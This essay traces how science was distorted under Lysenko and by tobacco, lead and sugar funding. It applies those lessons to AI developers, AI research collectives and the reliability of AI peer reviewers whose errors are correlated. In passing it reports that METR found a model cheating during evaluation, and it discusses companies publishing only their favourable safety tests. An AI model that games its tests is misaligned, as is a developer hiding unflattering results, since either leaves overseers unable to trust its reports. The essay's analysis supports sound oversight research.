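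Lysenko prepared the agricultural academy's August 1948 session in secret, and most of his critics did not attend. Only eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics. At the end, Lysenko announced that the Party's Central Committee had examined and approved his report, so anyone who disagreed with him was disagreeing with the Party. Three of the eight recanted at once and four did so later. The Party expelled the eighth, Joseph Rapoport, who needed ten years to get back into science.

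Two weeks later, the minister of higher education ordered universities to dismiss everyone who had actively opposed Michurinist biology. They dismissed 127 teachers that autumn, including 66 professors. According to a later commission on the history of Soviet genetics, several thousand people lost their jobs, their rank or their leadership positions. Officials withdrew and destroyed several textbooks, and destroyed laboratory strains that geneticists had spent years breeding. Prezent became head of biology at Moscow State University.

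Some plant breeders kept using genetics but said they were using Lysenko's methods. Pavel Luk'ianenko, who had bred a rust-resistant, high-yielding wheat by genetic methods, told the session that his work was based on Michurinist biology. This let useful research continue, but it also made the evidence misleading, because officials who looked at Luk'ianenko's harvests would have credited the wrong theory.

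### Correction from outside

Lysenko's doctrine spread to much of Eastern Europe and to China, and some Japanese biologists took it seriously until the mid-1950s, but it never took over the whole field. Genetics continued elsewhere, and the American geneticist Hermann Muller and the British physiologist Henry Dale resigned from the Soviet Academy of Sciences in protest. *Human genetics in troubled times and places* describes how Hans Stubbe, in East Germany, repeated Lysenkoist experiments under controlled conditions and got the opposite results.

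When James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953, even people outside biology could see that Lysenko was wrong. In 1955 more than 300 Soviet scientists, including several leaders of the nuclear programme, signed a letter asking the Party to end his dominance. Lysenko lost the presidency of the agricultural academy but kept the favour of the new leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Some geneticists found shelter in physics institutes. The biologist Zhores Medvedev wrote a critical history that circulated in manuscript, and an American geneticist arranged its publication abroad.

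Genetics returned fully to research and teaching only after Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964. Even then, the man who had chaired the 1948 session ran the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978. Foreign scientists had preserved the knowledge that Soviet biology needed, but they could not make the government use it.

### Why the Party backed Lysenko

The historian Loren Graham, in *Science and Philosophy in the Soviet Union* (1972), found little in Marxist philosophy that required Lysenko's biology, though many writers have treated the affair as a warning about Marxist doctrine. Lysenko did use Marxist language, and Stalin had sympathised since 1906 with the idea that organisms inherit acquired traits. But when Stalin edited Lysenko's 1948 speech, he toned down its talk of social class. Two years later he intervened in linguistics and sided with a traditional, international theory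 against a supposedly revolutionary Soviet one. As far as anyone can tell, he was right about the linguistics, but linguists had no more control over that decision than biologists had over the one in their field.

David Joravsky, in *The Lysenko Affair* (1970), put more weight on farming. Stalin had forced peasants onto collective farms and seized their grain, and officials wanted a quick remedy for the crisis that followed. Young criticises Joravsky in a Marxist essay, *Getting Started on Lysenkoism* (1978), but accepts his finding that Lysenko did not derive his ideas from older theories about inheriting acquired traits. Soyfer emphasises dictatorship and Lysenko's dishonesty.

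Krementsov and deJong-Lambert emphasize the role of patrons and career opportunities in Lysenko's rise. The government was opening new institutes faster than it could find qualified staff, and it distrusted scientists trained before the revolution, so a peasant's son with a practical idea could advance quickly. One chapter in their book argues that the newspapers praising Lysenko were repeating the views of Ukrainian agriculture officials, who had their own motives for promoting him.

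These explanations are compatible. The farming crisis explains why officials wanted a quick remedy, and patronage helps explain why they chose Lysenko's. *The Problem of Lysenkoism* (Lewontin and Levins, 1976) likewise attributes the affair to a combination of "ideological, material and political circumstances". But none of these causes could have closed a whole field without central control. Britain had Marxist biologists too. One British author wrote a book supporting Lysenko, and the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, a Communist, refrained for a time from criticising the 1948 session. British genetics carried on because neither of them could remove anyone who disagreed from their post.

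### How much harm he did to harvests

Collectivisation and the seizure of grain explain the famine of 1932–1933, which killed about 6 million people, much better than Lysenko's influence does. Popular accounts sometimes blame him for famine, but the timing makes this doubtful for 1932–1933. Farms had only just begun to use vernalised seed on a large scale, and Lysenko did not yet run the agricultural academy.

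His effect on later harvests is harder to measure. Young reports that Lewontin and Levins found no clear sign of damage in wheat yields. But steady yields may partly reflect the work of breeders like Luk'ianenko, and they don't show how much more Vavilov's institutes would have achieved if the government had left them alone. Another of Lysenko's schemes, planting in clusters on the theory that members of a species don't compete with one another, wasted an estimated one billion roubles. The damage to education is clearer. According to Young, generations of Soviet medical students learned no genetics.

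### Whether the bomb saved physics

Soviet physics survived, though its critics used similar methods. They condemned relativity and quantum mechanics for "idealism", meaning that the theories made reality depend on the mind. As in biology, the struggle was also over jobs. Physicists at Moscow State University resented the Academy of Sciences' control of journals and money, and after the August session they saw a chance to attack. An organising committee met 41 times to prepare a national conference for March 1949, with 600 participants and speeches approved in advance, but the conference never took place.

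The usual explanation is that Igor Kurchatov, who led the atomic bomb project, warned the secret police chief Lavrenty Beria that the conference would disrupt work on the bomb. Borinskaya and colleagues also credit the military importance of nuclear research. The Independent's *Obituary* of Yuli Khariton, one of the bomb's designers, reports that the physicist Lev Landau called the survival of Soviet physics the first successful case of nuclear deterrence. If Khariton needed someone, he could telephone Beria and tell him not to exile that person.

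Kojevnikov found no document supporting the story about Kurchatov. He doubts that Kurchatov had enough influence in March 1949, because the first Soviet bomb was not tested until that August. The Party's Secretariat made the decision by approving a short note from a propaganda official, who recommended postponing the conference and proposed no new date. It apparently did so without much discussion, and Kojevnikov found no sign that Beria or Stalin took part. He suspects a quiet intrigue involving Nikolai Vavilov's brother Sergei, a physicist and president of the Academy of Sciences. He also notes that the draft resolution would have humiliated leading physicists and given the universities more influence, but would not have banned any theory.

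The story could still be true, because a private warning might have left no document. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that the bomb project protected people who worked on it and that the committee's speakers did not attack them. The project may also have protected physics in a way that did not depend on anyone's influence, because a failed bomb test is obvious, whereas a poor harvest could be due to drought, bad management or, as Lysenko often claimed, sabotage.

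### A developer in the Party's place

The developer of an AI research collective could have more control over its members than the Party had over biologists. It would choose how to train every agent, which data and tools each could use, which of them could communicate, and what counted as success. Soviet officials took 17 years to bring biology fully under control, from the order to plant vernalised seed to the August session. A developer would have that control from the start, and could spread a mistaken view through the collective with a single round of training.

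The developer would often have good reason to want accurate results. A company that sells medicines, for example, loses money if they don't work. This gives some protection, but less than it seems. Stalin wanted wheat too, yet when scientists wrote to the Central Committee about Lysenko's failings, its leaders preferred his promises. A developer might make a similar mistake about a project in which it had invested heavily, or about whether its own models were dangerous. It could influence research without threatening anyone, just by choosing what to fund. Unlike the Soviet state, though, a company can't imprison its critics, and its human employees can resign and speak publicly.

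The agents might be less able than Soviet geneticists to correct an error. Lysenko's critics knew that he was wrong. Some kept working in secret, and others were ready to teach genetics again when the government let them. Agents retrained to accept a false theory might sincerely believe it, and then they would not abandon it just because the pressure ended. A developer could guard against this by keeping older versions of its models and giving them the same evidence. If the old and new versions disagreed, people would know that the training, rather than the evidence, might explain the new conclusion.

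Older versions may share the developer's original mistakes, so people would still need researchers whom the developer does not control and who don't rely on copies of its models. Stubbe could test Lysenko's claims with ordinary plants and careful controls, but these researchers might need private data or an enormous amount of computing power to check an AI collective's claims. If the developer could ignore their findings, as the Soviet government ignored outsiders' findings for years, a regulator or the developer's customers would have to be able to make it respond.

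## Industry-funded research on tobacco, lead and sugar

Lysenko defeated his critics because the Soviet state could dismiss and arrest them. The American tobacco, lead and sugar industries, which had no such power, paid for research and chose which results to publicise. Many of the studies they used were honest work by respected scientists. These cases are a problem for step 5 of the argument, because an AI research collective might keep all the formal rules of science and still mislead the people who rely on it.

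### Tobacco

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the world's largest-circulation magazine, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". The next year doctors in New York reported that mice painted with cigarette tar developed tumours. The heads of six tobacco companies hired the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, the firm's head, John W. Hill, convinced them that supporting science would be better than shunning it.

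In January 1954 the tobacco industry paid to publish "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in hundreds of newspapers. According to *The perils of ignoring history* (2009), its message was that the industry cared about the public's health above everything else. The companies also set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee under the prominent geneticist C. C. Little. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* notes that his associate scientific director, Robert Hockett, came from the Sugar Research Foundation, which the sugar industry had founded in 1943.

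*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) draws on a history by Oreskes and Erik Conway to distinguish two of the committee's methods. In selective sharing, the industry publicised independent research that suited it. In 1954, for instance, the committee sent a pamphlet of favourable findings to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. In biased production, the industry paid for its own studies and published only those with favourable results.

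The committee also supported Wilhelm Hueper, who studied asbestos at the National Cancer Institute. His research was sound, and asbestos does cause lung cancer. His work helped the tobacco industry because evidence of other causes of lung cancer made the role of cigarettes look less certain.

Internal documents released in 1990s lawsuits show that the companies' own research had linked smoking to disease before they began the campaign. The cigarette maker Brown & Williamson stated the aim in a 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product." Brandt (2012), in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest*, argues that the campaign depended on giving academic scientists ties to the industry. It is harder to show how much difference the campaign made. Weatherall and colleagues point out that smoking was part of everyday life, even for doctors and legislators, and that the companies gave politicians a lot of money, so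 policy might have changed slowly anyway.

### Lead

In the 1920s American companies began adding a lead compound to petrol to stop engines knocking. After several workers who made the compound died in 1924, the industry turned to Robert Kehoe, a doctor at the University of Cincinnati. He became medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, and ran a university laboratory that the industry paid for.

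Kehoe argued that everybody has some lead in their body, that the body gets rid of what it takes in, and that lead does harm only above a threshold, which he put at about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. To support this, he cited the lead he had found in Mexican farmers who lived far from traffic. He took that lead to be natural, though lead-glazed cookware is a likelier source. Anyone who wanted to restrict leaded petrol had to show him evidence of harm below the threshold. This requirement resembled organised scepticism, but hardly anyone else could supply the evidence, because for about forty years most American research on lead and health came from Kehoe and others whom the industry funded.

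Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, challenged Kehoe's view. He had worked out the age of the Earth from lead isotopes, which required building a very clean laboratory because lead from the air and from people's skin kept getting into his samples. In 1965 he argued that Americans carried roughly 100 times as much lead as their distant ancestors, and that Kehoe had mistaken a typical level for a natural one. Kehoe reviewed the paper for the journal and recommended publishing it, though he thought it naive. Patterson and his colleagues later measured lead in layers of Greenland ice and found that it had risen steeply since about 1940.

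Patterson's measurements did not show that ordinary exposure hurt anyone. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman reported that children near Boston whose baby teeth contained the most lead scored about four points lower on IQ tests than those with the least, although none had obvious symptoms of poisoning. In 1991 two psychologists who had been expert witnesses for companies in a lead pollution lawsuit accused him of scientific misconduct. A university hearing board cleared him in 1992, and a federal review found errors in his work but no misconduct.

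Some of Needleman's critics asked fair questions about which children he had left out and what besides lead might explain the children's scores. Merton's norms require scientists to ask such questions, but they don't help an outsider tell whether a critic wants an answer or only wants to delay one.

### Sugar

Nutrition scientists in the 1950s and 1960s disagreed about why so many people were dying of heart disease. John Yudkin blamed sugar, while Ancel Keys, Fredrick Stare and Mark Hegsted blamed saturated fat and cholesterol, as *The Impact of Free Sugar on Human Health* recounts. By the 1980s the fat theory had become the dominant one.

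*Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz, 2016) uses the Sugar Research Foundation's internal documents to show that the foundation took part in the debate over sugar and heart disease. After a burst of press coverage of sugar's risks in 1965, the foundation commissioned a review of the evidence from Stare's department at Harvard. It paid about $48,000 in 2016 dollars, according to *Sugar industry funding of research, 1967 style* (Nestle, 2016). *Sugar Industry Secretly Paid for Favorable Harvard Research*, in Scientific American, reports that the foundation made its objective clear and examined drafts.

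The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the review in two parts in 1967. It concluded that there was "no doubt" that the only dietary change needed to prevent heart disease was to eat less cholesterol and replace saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat (quoted in UCSF's *Sugar papers reveal industry role shifting national heart disease focus*, 2016). *In defense of sugar* describes a double standard in the review, which stressed the uncertainty of the evidence against sugar and overstated the certainty of the evidence against fat. The review's authors did not disclose the foundation's funding, but the journal did not require such disclosures until 1984.

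In 2018 the historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer replied in *Science* that there was no "smoking gun", according to CUNY School of Public Health's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018). They argued that by the 1960s extensive research had already led a coalition of scientists close to the NIH and the American Heart Association to regard fat as a likely cause of heart disease. Reason Foundation's *The Reality Behind the ‘Big Sugar’ Conspiracy Theory* adds that Hegsted had published an equation in 1965 for how dietary fats affect blood cholesterol. Powerful food producers had also been paying for influential nutrition studies since the Second World War, according to getAbstract's *Summary of Was There Ever Really a “Sugar Conspiracy”?*.

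In *The sugar industry's influence on policy* (2018), Kearns, Schmidt and colleagues replied that the two historians had criticised news stories, press releases and a podcast rather than the team's peer-reviewed papers.

Johns and Oppenheimer seem right that the sugar industry did not invent the fat theory, and nobody has shown that the debate would have ended differently without the review. But because such funding was normal, more of the literature may have the same problem. Hegsted believed in the fat theory before he took the foundation's money, but that does not clear the foundation, which may have hired him for that belief.

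### Sponsored trials in general

People remember these cases because they were scandals, so they can't show how much industry money affects research in general. Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, is better evidence. It combines 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

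Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the evidence for the first finding as moderate quality and the evidence for the second as low quality.

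The sponsored studies looked no worse by the usual standards. They were as good at assigning patients to treatments and following them up, and better at blinding, but their conclusions matched their results less often. The reviewers infer a bias that the standard checks miss. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, list ways it could arise, such as comparing a new drug with too low a dose of an old one, measuring something easier to improve than survival, or leaving negative results unpublished. Some of the gap might not come from bias, because a company has good reason to pay for trials of drugs it expects to work.

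The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports that animal experiments on statins, a class of heart drugs, showed larger estimated benefits when industry hadn't funded them. Even so, 18 of the 19 industry-funded studies reached conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 others, though chance could explain that difference.

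### Paying scientists who already agree

Holman and Bruner argue in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017) that industry money can bias a field without changing what any scientist does. Most discussion of industry money assumes that it works by changing scientists' behavior.

Their example is a group of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. An irregular heartbeat often comes before a fatal heart attack, so some cardiologists expected the drugs to save lives. The Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown was cautious and judged such drugs by whether patients survived, which took years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded both men but cancelled Winkle's contracts when he began to find deadly side effects. Industry money did not change Morganroth's views, but it let him publish a great deal,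 and he went on to organise conferences and advise the US Food and Drug Administration. His quick measure gradually became the standard one, even among researchers without industry funding.

A large randomised trial then measured deaths. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on two of the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, *Final report CAST study*, 1991). Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

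They turned the case into a simulation by changing Zollman's network model. Withholding the drug succeeds 50% of the time and giving it succeeds 45% of the time, but each of 20 researchers has her own method of measuring success, which may flatter the drug or count against it. A company funds anyone whose method makes the drug look good enough, and the money lets her run *F* more trials per round. Now and then a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of one of the others. The chance that she copies researcher *k* is

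*E*ₖ / Σ*E*ₙ,

where *E*ₖ is the number of trials that *k* runs per round and the sum covers everyone the newcomer could copy. Researchers run 75 trials a round on average without funding. If *F* is 100, someone with funding runs about 175, and her method is more than twice as likely to spread.

Even modest funding from the company made the community less likely to settle on the better option. This happened only when researchers used a variety of methods, because otherwise the company had nothing to choose between. The variety that Longino wanted for the sake of criticism also gives a sponsor more to select from.

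Public funding can make the effects of industry funding worse. Holman and Bruner added a public funder to their model that supports anyone who runs at least 75 trials a round. Productivity is initially spread evenly between 50 and 100 trials, so half of researchers qualify without help. With 20 extra trials from the company, anyone who would have run at least 55 qualifies, which is 90% of researchers. The simulated community did much better when the public funder ignored work done with company money. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto doubt that a real funder could identify that work, because researchers often fail to disclose their funding. In their model, the company has to learn by experience whose methods suit it, and it still misleads the field. Giving some grants at random counteracted the effect.

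### Passing on only the favourable studies

Weatherall and colleagues also start from Zollman's model, but they add policymakers, who do no experiments, and a propagandist, who sees every study and forwards to the policymakers only those that support the wrong conclusion. Although the propagandist fabricates nothing, under many conditions the scientists converged on the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite.

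Suppose a company sells an old treatment that works half the time, and a new one works 60% of the time. A health official knows only that the new treatment's success rate is either 60% or 40%, and she starts out thinking the two equally likely. By Bayes's rule, each success she hears about multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5.

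Twenty honest teams each try the new treatment on ten patients. One team sees three successes, two teams see four, four teams see five, six teams see six, four teams see seven, two teams see eight, and one team sees nine. The company sends the official only the three studies with fewer than five successes.

| What the official reads | Successes | Her probability that the new treatment is better |
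|---|---|---|
| All 20 studies | 120 of 200 | over 99.99% |
| The company's three | 11 of 30 | 4% |
| Those three and two with six successes | 23 of 50 | 16% |
| Those three and four with six successes | 35 of 70 | 50% |
| Those three and six with six successes | 47 of 90 | 84% |

The official has reasoned correctly from the studies she has seen, and nothing in them is false. She reaches the wrong conclusion because she doesn't know that the company chose them. If she knew that 20 teams had run trials and that these three were the only ones with fewer than five successes, she would be over 99.99% sure from the same three studies that the new treatment was better. She can get this information from a public register that lists every trial before it starts, provided nobody can run trials without registering them.

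Larger studies would also protect the official. If two teams had treated 100 patients each, the company would have had a misleading study to send her only about 3% of the time. Adding more small studies might not help, because she could still read only a few, and the company could choose from more results that were misleading by chance.

Biased production works in the same way. Weatherall and colleagues found that a propagandist should split a fixed budget into the smallest possible studies. With 1,000 patients, a propagandist could run 1,000 single-patient studies and report only those in which the treatment failed.

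They also found that slow agreement, which can help Zollman's scientists, gives the propagandist more time to collect misleading results. Simulated journalists who reported one study from each side, as US broadcasting rules encouraged from 1949 to 1987, also made the public slower to reach a conclusion but did not reverse what it eventually believed.

### How long correction took

The US Surgeon General's report on smoking came out in 1964, fourteen years after a major medical journal published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*, a lawsuit settlement in 1998 dissolved the industry's research committee, by then called the Council for Tobacco Research, and a court ruling in 2006 barred American tobacco companies from rebuilding it. Industry-funded and independent studies still reach very different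 findings about newer products. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* cites a 2019 analysis of 94 publications on e-cigarettes, in which 95.1% of studies without conflicts of interest found potential harm, compared with 7.7% of those the tobacco industry funded.

Scientists warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, but the United States banned it for road vehicles only in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Evidence of harm was only part of the reason the United States moved away from leaded petrol. Lead also ruins catalytic converters, which most new cars had from 1975 to clean their exhaust. By about 1990 the average level of lead in Americans' blood had fallen by more than three-quarters.

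In each case, someone could collect evidence without the industry's permission. Doctors could count deaths among smokers, and Patterson could measure lead in ice. The mistake about the heart drugs was corrected fastest, in about ten years, because a publicly funded trial measured the outcome that mattered.

### AI companies and the evidence about their models

Outsiders can test an AI model a company has released, but they usually can't study one it uses only internally, see the training data, or repeat the training. On questions that require any of these, AI companies are closer to Kehoe's position than to the tobacco industry's.

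Some companies have become more careful about what they publish. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for some papers on generative AI, and that people familiar with the policy said the company was reluctant to release research that made its Gemini models look worse than rivals. In December 2025 *Wired* reported that an economist had left OpenAI after complaining that its economic research was turning into advocacy, a claim the company disputed. A company can have good reasons to keep methods secret from its competitors, but readers of its published work can't tell whether it held back a paper for that reason or because the findings were embarrassing.

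*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) describes the closest case to selective sharing in AI. Chatbot Arena ranked models by asking people which of two answers they preferred. The study found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could choose which scores to make public. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. The leaderboard's operators disputed parts of the study.

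Outside testers get some access to AI models, often on the company's terms. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI gave it the model's reasoning and answered questions about the model's training. METR could not verify all the answers, and it disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report before publication. More encouragingly, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models that same month, including unflattering results, and METR reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in June 2026. AI companies have a motive to find faults in their rivals' models, which tobacco companies lacked because they all sold the same hazard. That motive is weaker for dangers that all AI companies' models share.

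An AI research collective would make both modelled strategies easier. A company could ask its agents for a thousand small, honest tests of whether its model is safe, each with slightly different instructions, and publish the hundred with the most favourable results. The sponsor in Holman and Bruner's model had to wait for researchers to leave. The company could instead copy the agents whose methods suited it and shut down the rest, doing in a day what took the drug companies ten years.

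Readers would need to know how many tests the agents had run, just as the official needed to know about the other 17 teams. A company's computers record this, but the company controls the records. An outside tester would need the right to inspect the records and to publish without the company's approval, and enough computing power to run the tests the company chose not to run.

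## Controlled tests of AI reviewers and shared errors

An outside tester with the right to inspect an AI company's records might find thousands of experiments, far more than people could read. AI models would probably have to do much of the checking, as they would in any AI research collective that reviewed its own work. Researchers have tested language models as reviewers, and on some measures the models easily beat people. It is much less clear whether a panel of AI reviewers provides many independent opinions.

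### Trials at two conferences

In the largest randomised trial, the AI system advised human reviewers rather than reviewing papers itself. The system, built on Claude Sonnet 3.5, commented on reviews for ICLR 2025, a large AI conference, in late 2024 (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*). It looked for vague criticisms, questions already answered in the paper, and rude remarks. The researchers randomly chose half of about 45,000 reviews to receive comments, which reviewers could ignore.

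Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments and 9.4% of the reviews in the control group. The revisions that followed comments added 80 words on average. Machine learning researchers who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews clearer and more informative than the same reviewers' first drafts. The system did not suggest new criticisms, and the trial did not test whether reviewers caught more errors or whether the conference accepted better papers.

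In autumn 2025, the organisers of AAAI-26, another AI conference, gave each of 22,977 papers a clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026). A frontier language model wrote all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar each. In a survey that drew 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest gap, 0.67 points on a five-point scale, was for identifying technical errors. But respondents also thought the AI reviews gave too much weight to minor issues and contained more technical errors than the human reviews did.

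These results are the opinions of people who chose to answer and knew which review came from AI, so they can't establish whether the errors were real. But they suggest that people and AI models notice different things. Among committee members, 46.6% said the AI review raised a concern that a human reviewer would have struggled to find, and 49.4% said it missed something a human reviewer would probably have caught.

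### Planted errors

Experimenters can measure a reviewer's accuracy directly by putting errors into papers themselves. Biswas and colleagues had a language model insert 783 errors into published papers, one per copy. Their AI review system examined each paper in five stages and could run code and search the web. It caught 64% of the errors, while a model given a single prompt caught 43%. It did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on errors about a paper's significance (45%). No human reviewers took part, so the result shows only that an elaborate AI system beats a simple one. Language models also wrote the errors and judged whether the reviews had caught them, so the test may leave out kinds of error that such models don't detect.

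A newer test does compare models with human reviewers. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, describes a preprint by Ruslan Rust's team at the University of Southern California. The team gave 15 language models the planted-error test that the *BMJ*'s reviewers had taken for the 2008 study. The human reviewers had found 27% of the errors. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96%, GPT-6.1 Sol found 94%, and even the weakest model found more than half. In a further test on 58 clinical trials published in 2026, detection reached 99%, which makes it less likely that the models did well only because the older papers were in their training data.

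Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the comparison with people somewhat unfair because a language model doesn't stop looking for errors. The *BMJ*'s reviewers may well have stopped early, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since those who didn't recommend rejection had found even fewer errors.

A detection rate also doesn't account for false alarms, so a reviewer that objected to every sentence would get a perfect score. *PaperCritic* (2026) reports that frontier models find most of the criticisms in high-quality reference reviews but add unsupported ones. Longer reviews can also score higher because they raise more concerns. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), reviews by a GPT model covered 52% of the concerns that human reviewers had raised about ICLR papers, while a single human reviewer covered 27% of the others'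 concerns. But the median GPT review listed 36 concerns and the median human review listed 11, and coverage was about equal after an adjustment for length.

### The claim that AI beats the best reviewers

In October 2026 Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard claimed that AI reviews are now better than the best that people write. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* describes their study. They took 134 reviews of 124 papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays its reviewers well, and generated a matching review for each with Anthropic's Claude Opus. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors judged ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review 87% of the time, which would be 26 of 30 judgements if each editor ranked all ten.

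In *The Machine Starts*, the political scientist Musgrave objects that the judges did not see the papers. They could tell which review was more thorough or better organised, but not whether its criticisms were correct, so a plausible invented objection would have counted as much as a real one. The judges also followed a fixed list of criteria, while a good reviewer picks out the few points that should decide whether a paper is accepted. Musgrave came to some of these doubts on his own, but he also gave the study to Claude Opus 5.5, which criticised it sharply. His experience slightly supports King and Worthington, since an AI reviewer found real weaknesses in their evidence.

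These studies used four different standards: a reviewer's own first draft, survey respondents' opinions, planted errors, and judges' preferences between reviews. Combining such results into a general claim that AI reviews are better risks what the philosopher Carole Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, calls "inference by false ascent". People make this mistake when they describe a measure more abstractly than its design allows and then use it for purposes it doesn't fit. For example, librarians first used the journal impact factor to decide which journals to buy, but people came to treat it as a measure of "scientific impact" in general, and then used it to judge individual articles and authors.

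Lee's main example is a set of machine learning models that predict whether a study will replicate. The developers trained them on 96 psychology studies and counted a replication as successful if the team that ran it thought so. By that measure, 39% of the replications in the source project succeeded, compared with 68% if success meant that the old and new data together gave a significant result. Lee thinks the combined data are a better guide to how much confidence a claim deserves. Yet the developers said their models predict "replicability" and recommended them for improving confidence in findings.

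By the same reasoning, a model's score of 96% on planted errors is a good reason to have it check the methods of clinical trials but a poor reason to let it choose which research to fund. Funding decisions depend on judging novelty and significance, and weak judgement of these was the most common complaint in the AAAI survey's written comments. Lee asks scientists to keep questioning what each tool is for and how reliable it is for that purpose, through open criticism of the kind Longino describes.

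### How many opinions a panel provides

An editor who doubts one AI reviewer can easily ask eight more, but their agreement means little if they make the same mistakes. As with any group of researchers, the average of *n* reviewers' estimates has variance *ρs*² + (1 − *ρ*)*s*²/*n*, where *s*² is the variance of each reviewer's error and *ρ* is the correlation between any two. A panel of *m* independent reviewers would have variance *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reviewers:

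*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

The formula assumes that every pair of reviewers is equally correlated. If nine reviewers are worth two, then 1 + 8*ρ* = 4.5, and *ρ* is about 0.44. As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/*ρ*, so adding more reviewers of that kind could not raise the total above about 2.3.

Kohli (2026) found almost exactly this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. He tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read two sentences and said whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had given. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more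 than the best single model (71.8%), while independent voters of the same ability would have reached about 94%.

Two other studies used the same approach. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten open-weight models, and *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 combinations of model and prompt on labelling products for online shops. The last column of the table is 1/*ρ*.

| Test | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective number | Most that any number could be worth |
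|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, pairs of sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Kohli, choosing the better of two answers | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 (implied by the formula) | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

None of these tasks is peer review. Many of Kohli's sentence pairs were ambiguous, but the nine models were worth only 2.7 independent ones even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguity doesn't explain the result. A panel with a low effective number can still be useful, since the *SynthAVE* panel was more accurate than any of its members.

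Correlation of this size would matter a lot to an editor. In Rust's test, Claude Opus 5.5 missed 4% of the planted errors and GPT-6.1 Sol missed 6%. If their misses were independent, only 0.24% of the errors would get past both. If their misses had a correlation of 0.44, a figure taken from Kohli's quite different task, 2.3% would get past both, nearly ten times as many.

Evidence from real papers is mixed on how similar AI reviewers are. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared reviews of 60 ICLR papers. AI reviews of the same paper averaged 0.882 on a measure of text similarity, while human reviews averaged 0.811. The AI reviewers also often used identical phrases about very different papers. Yet the six AI reviewers in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) ranked 150 papers quite differently, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.66. Anthropic's Haiku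 and Sonnet rated 7% to 17% of the papers "weak accept" or better, while Google's models rated at least 80% that highly.

Both results can be true, because two reviewers can raise the same points in the same words and weigh them differently. Disagreement about ratings doesn't prove that reviewers are independent, because one model may be stricter than another while both miss the same flaw.

### Different models, tools and data

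Törnberg's proposal to choose reviewers from different model families should help if models share more errors within families than between them. In the *SynthAVE* test, the average correlation between models' errors was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Kohli found a much smaller difference (0.44 and 0.39), and his most correlated pair, Claude and Gemini, came from different families and had a correlation of 0.60. When he kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the panel was worth 1.93 reviewers, less than the original nine-model panel was worth. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* likewise reports that changing the family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors.

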